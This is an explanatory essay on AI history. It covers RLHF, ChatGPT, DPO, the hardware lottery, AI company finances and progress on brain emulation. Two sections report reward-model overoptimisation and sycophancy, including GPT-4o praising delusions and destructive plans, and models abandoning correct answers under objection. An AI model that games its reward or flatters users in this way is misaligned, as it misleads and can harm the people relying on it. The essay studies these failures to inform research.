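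The tuned model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third stage, which worked better than strengthening the drift penalty.

The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few individuals. But it had learned what these contractors preferred under instructions OpenAI wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that those preferences represent human values in general.

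### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), its training closely followed InstructGPT's. OpenAI started with a newer pretrained model from the GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

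ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Fortune (2023). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million by the end of December and 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram took two and a half years, according to ITIF (2023), a technology-policy think tank. The UBS figure is an outside estimate based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters report. Demand often overloaded ChatGPT's servers, and by February OpenAI was testing a $20 monthly subscription.

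### What did feedback contribute?

OpenAI argued in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that feedback "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users found hard to reach. The amount of training compute is consistent with this explanation, since InstructGPT's imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and its reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

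The rankings also contained very little information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. Rankings for 33,000 prompts therefore carry at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, whereas GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text. Turing had worried about this limit on teaching by reward and punishment. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and in programming, although both made up a tiny part of its tuning data. It seems unlikely that so little information taught it either skill. GPT-3 already had some of these skills, and it gave the answer to one question about a piece of code about half the time.

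Human feedback can teach a new skill, as Hopper's backflip shows, but Hopper learned from feedback alone and needed only one behaviour. Language models got most of their ability from pretraining, and feedback trained them to use it in response to a plain request.

That still doesn't explain ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI had offered early InstructGPT models to customers since January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default a year later, without attracting nearly 100 million people. ChatGPT used almost the same method, so the free web page and the conversational format must have mattered a lot. Their effects can't be cleanly separated because OpenAI changed the pretrained model, the data and the interface together. I suspect feedback was necessary but not sufficient, because people probably wouldn't have kept using a free page that often answered their questions with more questions.

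It is also unclear how much the reinforcement learning itself added. According to an explanation VentureBeat quoted the week ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had trained its previous model, text-davinci-002, to imitate human examples and the highest-scoring answers from other models. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, used the full method, including reinforcement learning. Imitating the highest-scoring answers also uses human judgement, but it is much simpler than reinforcement learning.

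### Replacing the labelers or the reward model

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaces some of the human feedback with feedback from a language model. Developers write a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles and learns to imitate the revisions. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and developers use these choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

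People still provided the comparisons for helpfulness, but none for harmlessness. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could help supervise other AI, which would be useful once systems produce work that people can't easily judge. It also wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request instead of dodging it. Outsiders can also read a written list, and developers can change it without collecting thousands of new labels. But the harmlessness judgements now come from a model that learned from human text and earlier human feedback, so it may repeat the mistakes of both.

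*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps the human comparisons but removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact best solution to the penalised objective, which multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by *e*^(score/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose there are only two answers, the original model gives each a probability of 50%, their scores are 2 and 1, and *β* is 1. The best tuned model gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Lowering *β* to 0.2 weakens the penalty, and the best tuned model then gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of more than 99%.

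The calculation also works backwards. Divide each new probability by the old one, take logarithms and multiply by *β*. In the example with a *β* of 1, this gives ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the scores. The rescaling factor would be hard to compute for real text, but it is the same for both answers and cancels out. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this lets developers put the model's own probabilities into the preference formula and train it directly on people's choices:

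Loss = −ln(chance, according to the model's implied scores, of the choice the person made)

The paper reports that the method performs similarly to or better than ordinary RLHF with almost no adjustment of the settings. This suggests that the comparisons matter more than the algorithm that learns from them. The method also takes less computation, since the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. Its disadvantage is that it learns from a fixed set of answers, like the Pong agent that received all its feedback at the start.

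### Too much of a good score

A reward model only approximates what people want, so beyond some point a higher score can stop indicating a better output. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then liked them less even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

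The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Two years later, OpenAI listed wordiness among ChatGPT's faults and attributed it to a similar bias among trainers, who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every stage of training would have been very expensive, so one fixed reward model stood in for the people and other reward models learned from its judgements. The true gain from training followed a curve:

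Gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

Here *d* measures drift as the square root of the average log-ratio in the penalty, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7, falls back to zero when *d* is 7.4, and then turns negative.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the same curve fitted well. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

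Better reward models help, but they improve slowly with more data and larger size. For summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers can't easily calculate how much more they need. They can limit the damage by stopping training early, strengthening the drift penalty or continuing to collect comparisons of the model's latest answers, but none of these makes the score correct.

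### Flattery

Even when a reward model predicts people's preferences accurately, the preferences themselves can be a problem. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, on four kinds of task. In existing comparison data, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

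ChatGPT's launch post had mentioned a related difficulty, that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". If a false answer convinces the labeler, the model gets the reward. Later systems partly avoid this on tasks such as mathematics by rewarding answers that pass a program's check, but no program can check whether personal advice is good.

The problem became public after Friday 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

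In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed a model update's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

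OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if its metrics were good, and to add an early trial for volunteers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also included a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy tests seem the most useful of these remedies, because a trial that measures whether users like a model will usually favour a flattering one.

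Sycophancy can be measured without asking whether users are pleased, by checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when someone objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran this test on 13 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely gave in, but every version with later training did so to some extent. When the objection named a different answer, most of the versions with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. For some versions, the later training had consisted only of imitating examples, so learning from people's preferences can't be the whole cause.

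## 2012 to 2026: how hardware, money and staff favoured one route

AlexNet's three creators trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Fourteen years later, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were together spending over $200 billion a quarter on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. One explanation for this growth is that deep learning worked better than other methods, so people paid for more of it. Another is lock-in, meaning that an early success attracted chips, money and researchers, which improved deep learning further while other methods lacked that support. The two explanations differ on what would have happened if another method had received the same support.

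### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks took about three decades to gain wide acceptance. Hooker attributes much of this delay to the central processors (CPUs) in ordinary computers.

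A CPU can run any mixture of instructions, but it works through them more or less in order and keeps fetching numbers from memory. A neural network mostly needs a single operation, matrix multiplication, on a huge scale. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers gives a million results. Each result takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, so the total is about 2 billion FLOP. No result depends on any other, so thousands of simple processors can work on them at once. The two tables contain only 2 million numbers, so a well-designed chip can do about 1,000 FLOP for every number it fetches.

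Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because drawing a game also means doing the same arithmetic on many points. According to Hooker, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Other methods gain less from these chips. A program that reasons with logical rules often has to finish one step before it can choose the next, and may need facts from anywhere in memory. A GPU's processors work in groups that carry out the same instruction at the same time, so they are poorly suited to a population of evolving programs like Friedberg's, whose instructions all differ. In a simulated brain, a signal that reaches a synapse may require only a few operations on numbers scattered across memory, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

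Hardware does not explain well why evolved neural networks lost, however. Testing such a network takes only forward passes, which are matrix multiplications too, and de Garis even had a machine built specially for evolving networks. Evolution's disadvantage is that, on any chip, each trial yields one number, while backpropagation yields a slope for every parameter.

In Hooker's history, symbolic AI won an earlier hardware lottery. It dominated the field from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and its main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited it well. People who wanted to build neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab added tools for them in 1992. Most of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s, including those of Japan's fifth-generation project, also favoured logic programming. These tools may have prolonged symbolic AI's lead, but it later lost that lead to neural networks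 running on gaming hardware.

Hooker worried more about the future. Developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and it made commercial sense only if customers would need the chip for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for methods that customers already use. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that tries to track how an object's parts are arranged. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard that she cites. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited chips, and Hooker admits such questions are hard to answer.

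*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that chips made for transformers may also lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time. Text diffusion is a questionable example, because many such models are built from transformer layers and use the same matrix multiplications.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would help create a market for the chips. This is realistic for a variation on deep learning, such as networks in which most weights are zero, but it would be much harder for a method with no customers.

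### Who does the research

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) looked for signs of lock-in among AI papers on arXiv, a public archive. It used a topic model, which infers a paper's subjects from its words, to measure how varied the subjects were each year, and found that this variety had stopped growing in recent years. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range than academic papers, concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and had more influence. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites the study for the estimate that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others.

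Klinger and his co-authors explain how a field can narrow even if everyone in it makes sensible choices. When many people use a method, others write software and collect data for it and train students in it, which makes it more attractive to the next researcher. Someone who continues to work on an alternative puts in all the money and effort but receives only part of the benefit if the alternative turns out to be needed. Economists' standard example of this kind of narrowing is the QWERTY keyboard. Another is the nuclear reactor, where early military demand favoured a light-water design that was less suitable for civilian power stations.

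The findings fit this theory, but they also fit the merit explanation. If one method is better, researchers will move to it and the range of topics will stop growing. Klinger and colleagues studied whether a popular method was crowding out others, and left open whether people would later regret the choice.

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compared the resources of companies and universities. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost of deep learning was pricing academics out. This matters for the lock-in question because one would expect university researchers to pursue methods with no immediate commercial use.

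A company can also hire far more people than any university department can. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article on the company's filing for a stock-market listing.

*Neurons spike back*, a 2018 paper by the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, describes the return of neural networks as the latest turn in a long conflict. Symbolic researchers wanted machines to deduce answers from rules, while connectionists, who favoured neural networks, wanted machines to infer the rules from examples. In this account, massive amounts of data and computing power allowed connectionists to revive the adaptive machines of the 1940s and 1950s and redefine the goals of AI.

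Whether deep learning "worked better" depends partly on the test. ImageNet graded programs only on their answers to new photographs, which suited a method that learns from a million labelled ones. A symbolic researcher might also have wanted a program to explain its answer, or to learn a category from one example. But the choice of test doesn't fully explain deep learning's success, since it also took over in speech recognition and translation, where ordinary users could judge the results.

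### From revenue to computation

After ChatGPT's launch, customers began to pay directly for large language models, which helped fund the computation for the next ones. The clearest figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The table combines them with press reports of both companies' third quarters.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Where the figures come from |
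|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Filing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $693 million | Filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $567 million | Company figures, as reported in the press |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed people, as reported in the press |

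American listing rules normally require an audit of full-year figures but not of half-year or quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from second-hand reports of a November 2026 investor call: The Straits Times's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The Straits Times warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

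In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 55% of its revenue. Its public offering, the largest ever, raised $81 billion from investors, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a December 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

The same report says that OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion in November, so the commitments equal 15 years of sales at that rate. Unnamed people gave the November figure and said it was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. Reuters could not immediately confirm this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly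 that the company had ended September close to $50 billion.

Much of this money goes to the large technology companies that own the data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and these sales account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, according to Nolan. *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's blog post (Fitzgerald, 2026), adds up capital spending by these three companies and Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The four companies forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026.

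Capital spending is only a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes Amazon's warehouses, for example, and many of the new computers will run finished models for customers instead of training new ones.

The four companies can't keep increasing their spending this fast out of their own income. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial article, compares the first nine months of 2025 and 2026. Capital spending rose from $257 billion to $497 billion, while cash from operations rose from $402 billion to $498 billion. That left the companies with about $1 billion, down from $144 billion a year earlier. When they announced their third-quarter results, they lost $900 billion of market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors were starting to compare the returns with the cost rather than reacting to a lack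 of customers, since Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year.

Training computation began growing long before this revenue existed. AlexNet's two graphics cards could each do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so six days of training took no more than about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, nearly 200,000 times as much, an average increase of about 4.6-fold a year. OpenAI didn't publish this figure for GPT-4, so later comparisons depend on outside estimates.

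Public funding for the other routes was tiny by comparison. The European Union's Human Brain Project had a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The four companies now spend that much in about half a day. The evolution machine that Starlab bought from de Garis's project cost half a million dollars, while Hooker cited an estimate of over $12 million for training GPT-3 once. She thought that new kinds of hardware would need sustained public money, and mentioned a $1.5 billion American programme and a $47 billion Chinese fund for semiconductors. She thought even sums of that size might be inadequate, because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

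### Merit or lock-in?

The order of events suggests that deep learning won its first victories on merit. In 2012 the connectionists had two gaming cards and little support from other computer vision researchers. A few months later, the European Union chose brain simulation for one of its largest research grants. If early money had decided the outcome, brain simulation should have done much better. Deep learning did benefit from decades of spending on video game hardware, the kind of luck Hooker describes in "The Hardware Lottery", but researchers pursuing other routes could buy the same cards.

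The enormous revenue from language models in 2026 shows that customers find them useful. It is only limited evidence that scaled deep learning is better than the other routes, because customers had no evolved or emulated alternative to choose from. A fairer test would give two methods the same budget and compare the results.

Researchers have run such tests on a small scale. With about the same computation, OpenAI's evolution strategies did almost as well on Atari games as a gradient-based method. So in games, where gradients are noisy, evolution's disadvantage was small enough that better chips or more researchers might have removed it. With text, however, every token provides an error signal that backpropagation can use in full, so an evolutionary method would need a very large advantage elsewhere to compensate.

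Lock-in is a more plausible explanation for the transformer's dominance over other neural networks, though two results suggest that it gained its early lead on merit. The original transformer beat its rivals with far less computation, before anyone had designed chips for it. Kaplan and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network. With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well, but they did worse on later tokens because they made poorer use of the earlier text.

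Newer designs have narrowed the gap. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a running summary of the text as a recurrent network does, so it needs much less computation than a transformer on long passages. In their tests, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, which is hard to explain if the transformer leads purely on merit. Gu and Dao also had to write special software to make Mamba run fast on GPUs, as Hooker would expect. But their result may not hold for models a hundred times larger. Mamba also learns by gradient descent, so its success would not help evolutionary search or brain emulation.

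A decisive test of a rival method would require training it at the scale of the leading models, and the cost of a single attempt now discourages anyone from trying a method without a record of success. A better method might therefore go untested. Klinger and colleagues quote an interview with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who took encouragement from the history of backpropagation. He said it had been "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything" for decades, until computers became powerful enough. He hoped his own work would succeed in the same way, and thought it might take another couple of decades.

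## 2013 to 2026: what brain emulation achieved

The European Union's Human Brain Project began in October 2013. Henry Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and the project aimed to build one by combining the findings of neuroscience in a single computer model. It also planned to develop computers that worked more like brains and to search hospital records for clues to brain diseases.

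In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. They called the project too narrow and badly run, and thought it might well fail. Its leaders had recently removed from the core programme most of the research on how brains produce thought and behaviour. Many critics also thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain. A mediation panel largely agreed with the critics in March 2015, and Markram lost control of the project.

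The project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid roughly two thirds. It left behind EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software; a detailed atlas of the human brain; and two large computers with neuron-like circuits. Its researchers also built simplified models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Neuroscientists can use all of this, but little of it helps anyone copy a particular brain.

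Markram's older Blue Brain Project continued separately. Its most significant recent model has 4.2 million neurons, over 400 times as many as his team's first simulated column of rat cortex, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The team still had no wiring diagram, so its software placed typical neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain built this way is realistic only in a statistical sense.

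A team led by Lu has simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, on a cluster of graphics processors, but the team had no map of a human brain's synapses to copy.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

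### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. It is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. Its 1986 wiring diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. In 2015 Urban claimed that scientists had already emulated this brain, and suggested that an ant's and then a mouse's might soon follow. Muehlhauser rejected the claim and expected scanning and neuroscience to lag far behind computing power.

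He was right on both points. The best-known attempt at the time was OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011. Its simulated neurons drove simulated muscles, which made a simulated worm crawl. But signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't react to its surroundings. The volunteers also lacked measurements for most of the real worm's ion channels and had to use values from other animals.

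A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reacts to its surroundings by sensing a chemical and zigzagging towards the source. It includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its builders checked the electrical behaviour of five of them against direct recordings. They estimated the rest from similar cells, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, sleep when they are ill or full, and leave a meal to look for a mate.

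Progress has been slow partly because most of the electrical measurements missing in 2008 are still missing. To measure a neuron's voltage directly, researchers usually have to cut the worm open and hold it still, and they can record only a few cells at a time. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active, covers many more cells but is slow. In one of the largest studies, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images a second.

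Many signals also bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues switched on individual worm neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to cells that the neurons don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

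Researchers also can't easily get around these gaps by pooling data from many worms. The original diagram combined several animals, but later studies found that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much these differences matter.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year, using about 127,400 of the neurons.

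Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, while the total gradually leaks away. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and sends a signal to its partners. Suppose each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above the resting level. A neuron with 30 synapses onto another adds 9 millivolts each time it fires, enough to make the other fire. A neuron with ten synapses adds only 3, so it has to fire at least three times in quick succession to have the same effect.

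The map supplied the number of synapses, and earlier predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger determined whether the neuron excited or inhibited its partners. Shiu's team had to choose only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

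They then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, and the neurons that detect touch on the antennae and trigger grooming. The model predicted which neurons would respond and which ones each behaviour depended on. The researchers checked these predictions in real flies by imaging neurons, silencing some genetically and switching others on with light. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

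This is some of the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can predict what a brain does. The model had only one adjustable number, so the team had little opportunity to fit it to the answers. But the main tests covered feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no body, and it leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

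### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

According to Barrientos in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced an emulated fly brain with a virtual body on 7 March 2026. Eon said it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. Futurism reported that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed this was the first whole-brain emulation to sense its surroundings and act on them through a body.

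Accounts of the work differ on basic facts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* gives the neuron count as over 125,000, while Barrientos gives 139,255. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* puts the accuracy of Shiu's earlier model at 95% instead of 91%. More importantly, Barrientos wrote that the fly worked without AI training, but The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon combined a published body model, a connectome and part of a visual system, and used deep reinforcement learning to make the result walk like a fly.

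Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint that shows why this matters. They connected a simulation of the nervous system of the worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. The fly's senses fed signals to the worm's neurons. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, and the fly learned to walk.

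A virtual fly that walks is therefore weak evidence that its brain model is accurate, because the trained part can compensate for an inaccurate one. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might have worked. He couldn't tell whether Eon's model was better than a random network, because the company had not published its methods. Shiu largely conceded the point, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

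Eon has shown a video of a virtual fly moving, but it has not shown that a copied brain produces the movement. The worm experiment doesn't prove that the fly connectome contributed nothing. Eon could test whether the connectome matters by scrambling the connections and training the fly again. It could also silence the neurons that real flies need for grooming and see whether the virtual fly stops grooming.

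### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest detailed map of its brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. The MICrONS consortium, which published the map in 2025, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse over nearly 20 hours. It then sliced and imaged the tissue, which produced over a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. The block contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the tracings of the axons (long output fibres) of about 1,700 neurons.

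Measuring both wiring and activity in the same animal is more valuable than mapping the wiring alone. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't follow individual neurons much more than a millimetre below the surface of a living mouse's brain. Researchers will therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape, chemistry and connections. They can learn to do this only from tissue in which they have measured both these features and the neurons' activity.

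In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a deep neural network on recordings of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, and it learned to predict how these neurons would respond to new videos. The team could reuse the network's shared core for new mice by retraining only the parts around it, much as developers pretrain a language model and then tune it. But the network learned from activity, not wiring, so it is a simulation in the sense above, like the model trained on a diary.

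### What larger brains would cost

The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. It includes the larval zebrafish, which is popular with researchers because its brain is transparent.

| Animal | Neurons | Detailed wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% |
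| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | Around a hundred |

Most of these recordings are too slow to capture every spike, but mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion. Mouse neurons are harder to trace than fly neurons, and checking the local branches of one large cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, which would cost $400 even at $10 an hour. A 2023 estimate put the cost of checking a whole mouse brain at $1 billion or more. At $1 billion, that is only $14 per neuron, but checking a human brain at the same rate would cost $1.2 trillion.

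Imaging is also slow. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the same machines would need nearly 10,000 years.

Computing power is much less of a problem, as Muehlhauser expected. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which a single modern graphics processor can supply. It also takes one or two terabytes of memory, several times more than one processor has, so engineers would have to split the model across several chips and pass signals between them quickly. More detailed neurons would need more computing power, memory and bandwidth, and researchers still don't know how much detail an emulation needs.

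Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling that question in worms, fish and flies before anyone spends billions on a mammal. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, less than a tenth of Anthropic's staff. Funding is also unreliable. The American government began a $150 million programme in 2023 to develop ways of mapping whole brains, but changes in its priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected a $33 million project to map part of the mouse hippocampus.

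### How deep learning traces neurons

Mapping came to require much less human work, largely because of deep learning. In 2018, researchers who traced a sample of fly neurons by hand spent about 11 hours on each. At that rate, the whole brain would have taken one person about 800 working years. FlyWire took 33 working years because neural networks did the first tracing and people only corrected it.

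The networks learn from images in which people have marked the outlines of cells. One type, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and repeatedly adds neighbouring points that it classifies as part of the same cell, so the traced shape grows outwards. Every mistake either splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. Even if the software fails to follow the axon only once in 10,000 slices, its trace will break in about five places.

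Newer software can also find many of these mistakes. Januszewski and colleagues described one such system, PATHFINDER, in a 2025 preprint. It generates many ways of joining the pieces and uses another network to identify which results have a plausible shape for a neuron. They report that people could check neurons 84 times as fast, but they used unusually good images, and other groups still need to test the system on different data. People's corrections also give developers more examples for training the next version.

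Another method would make perfect tracing less important. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 18 proteins. It then swells the tissue to five times its normal width, so that the combinations can be distinguished with an ordinary light microscope. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. Software can use them to match pieces of the same neuron across a gap. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Getting the viruses into nearly every neuron of a whole brain remains unsolved.

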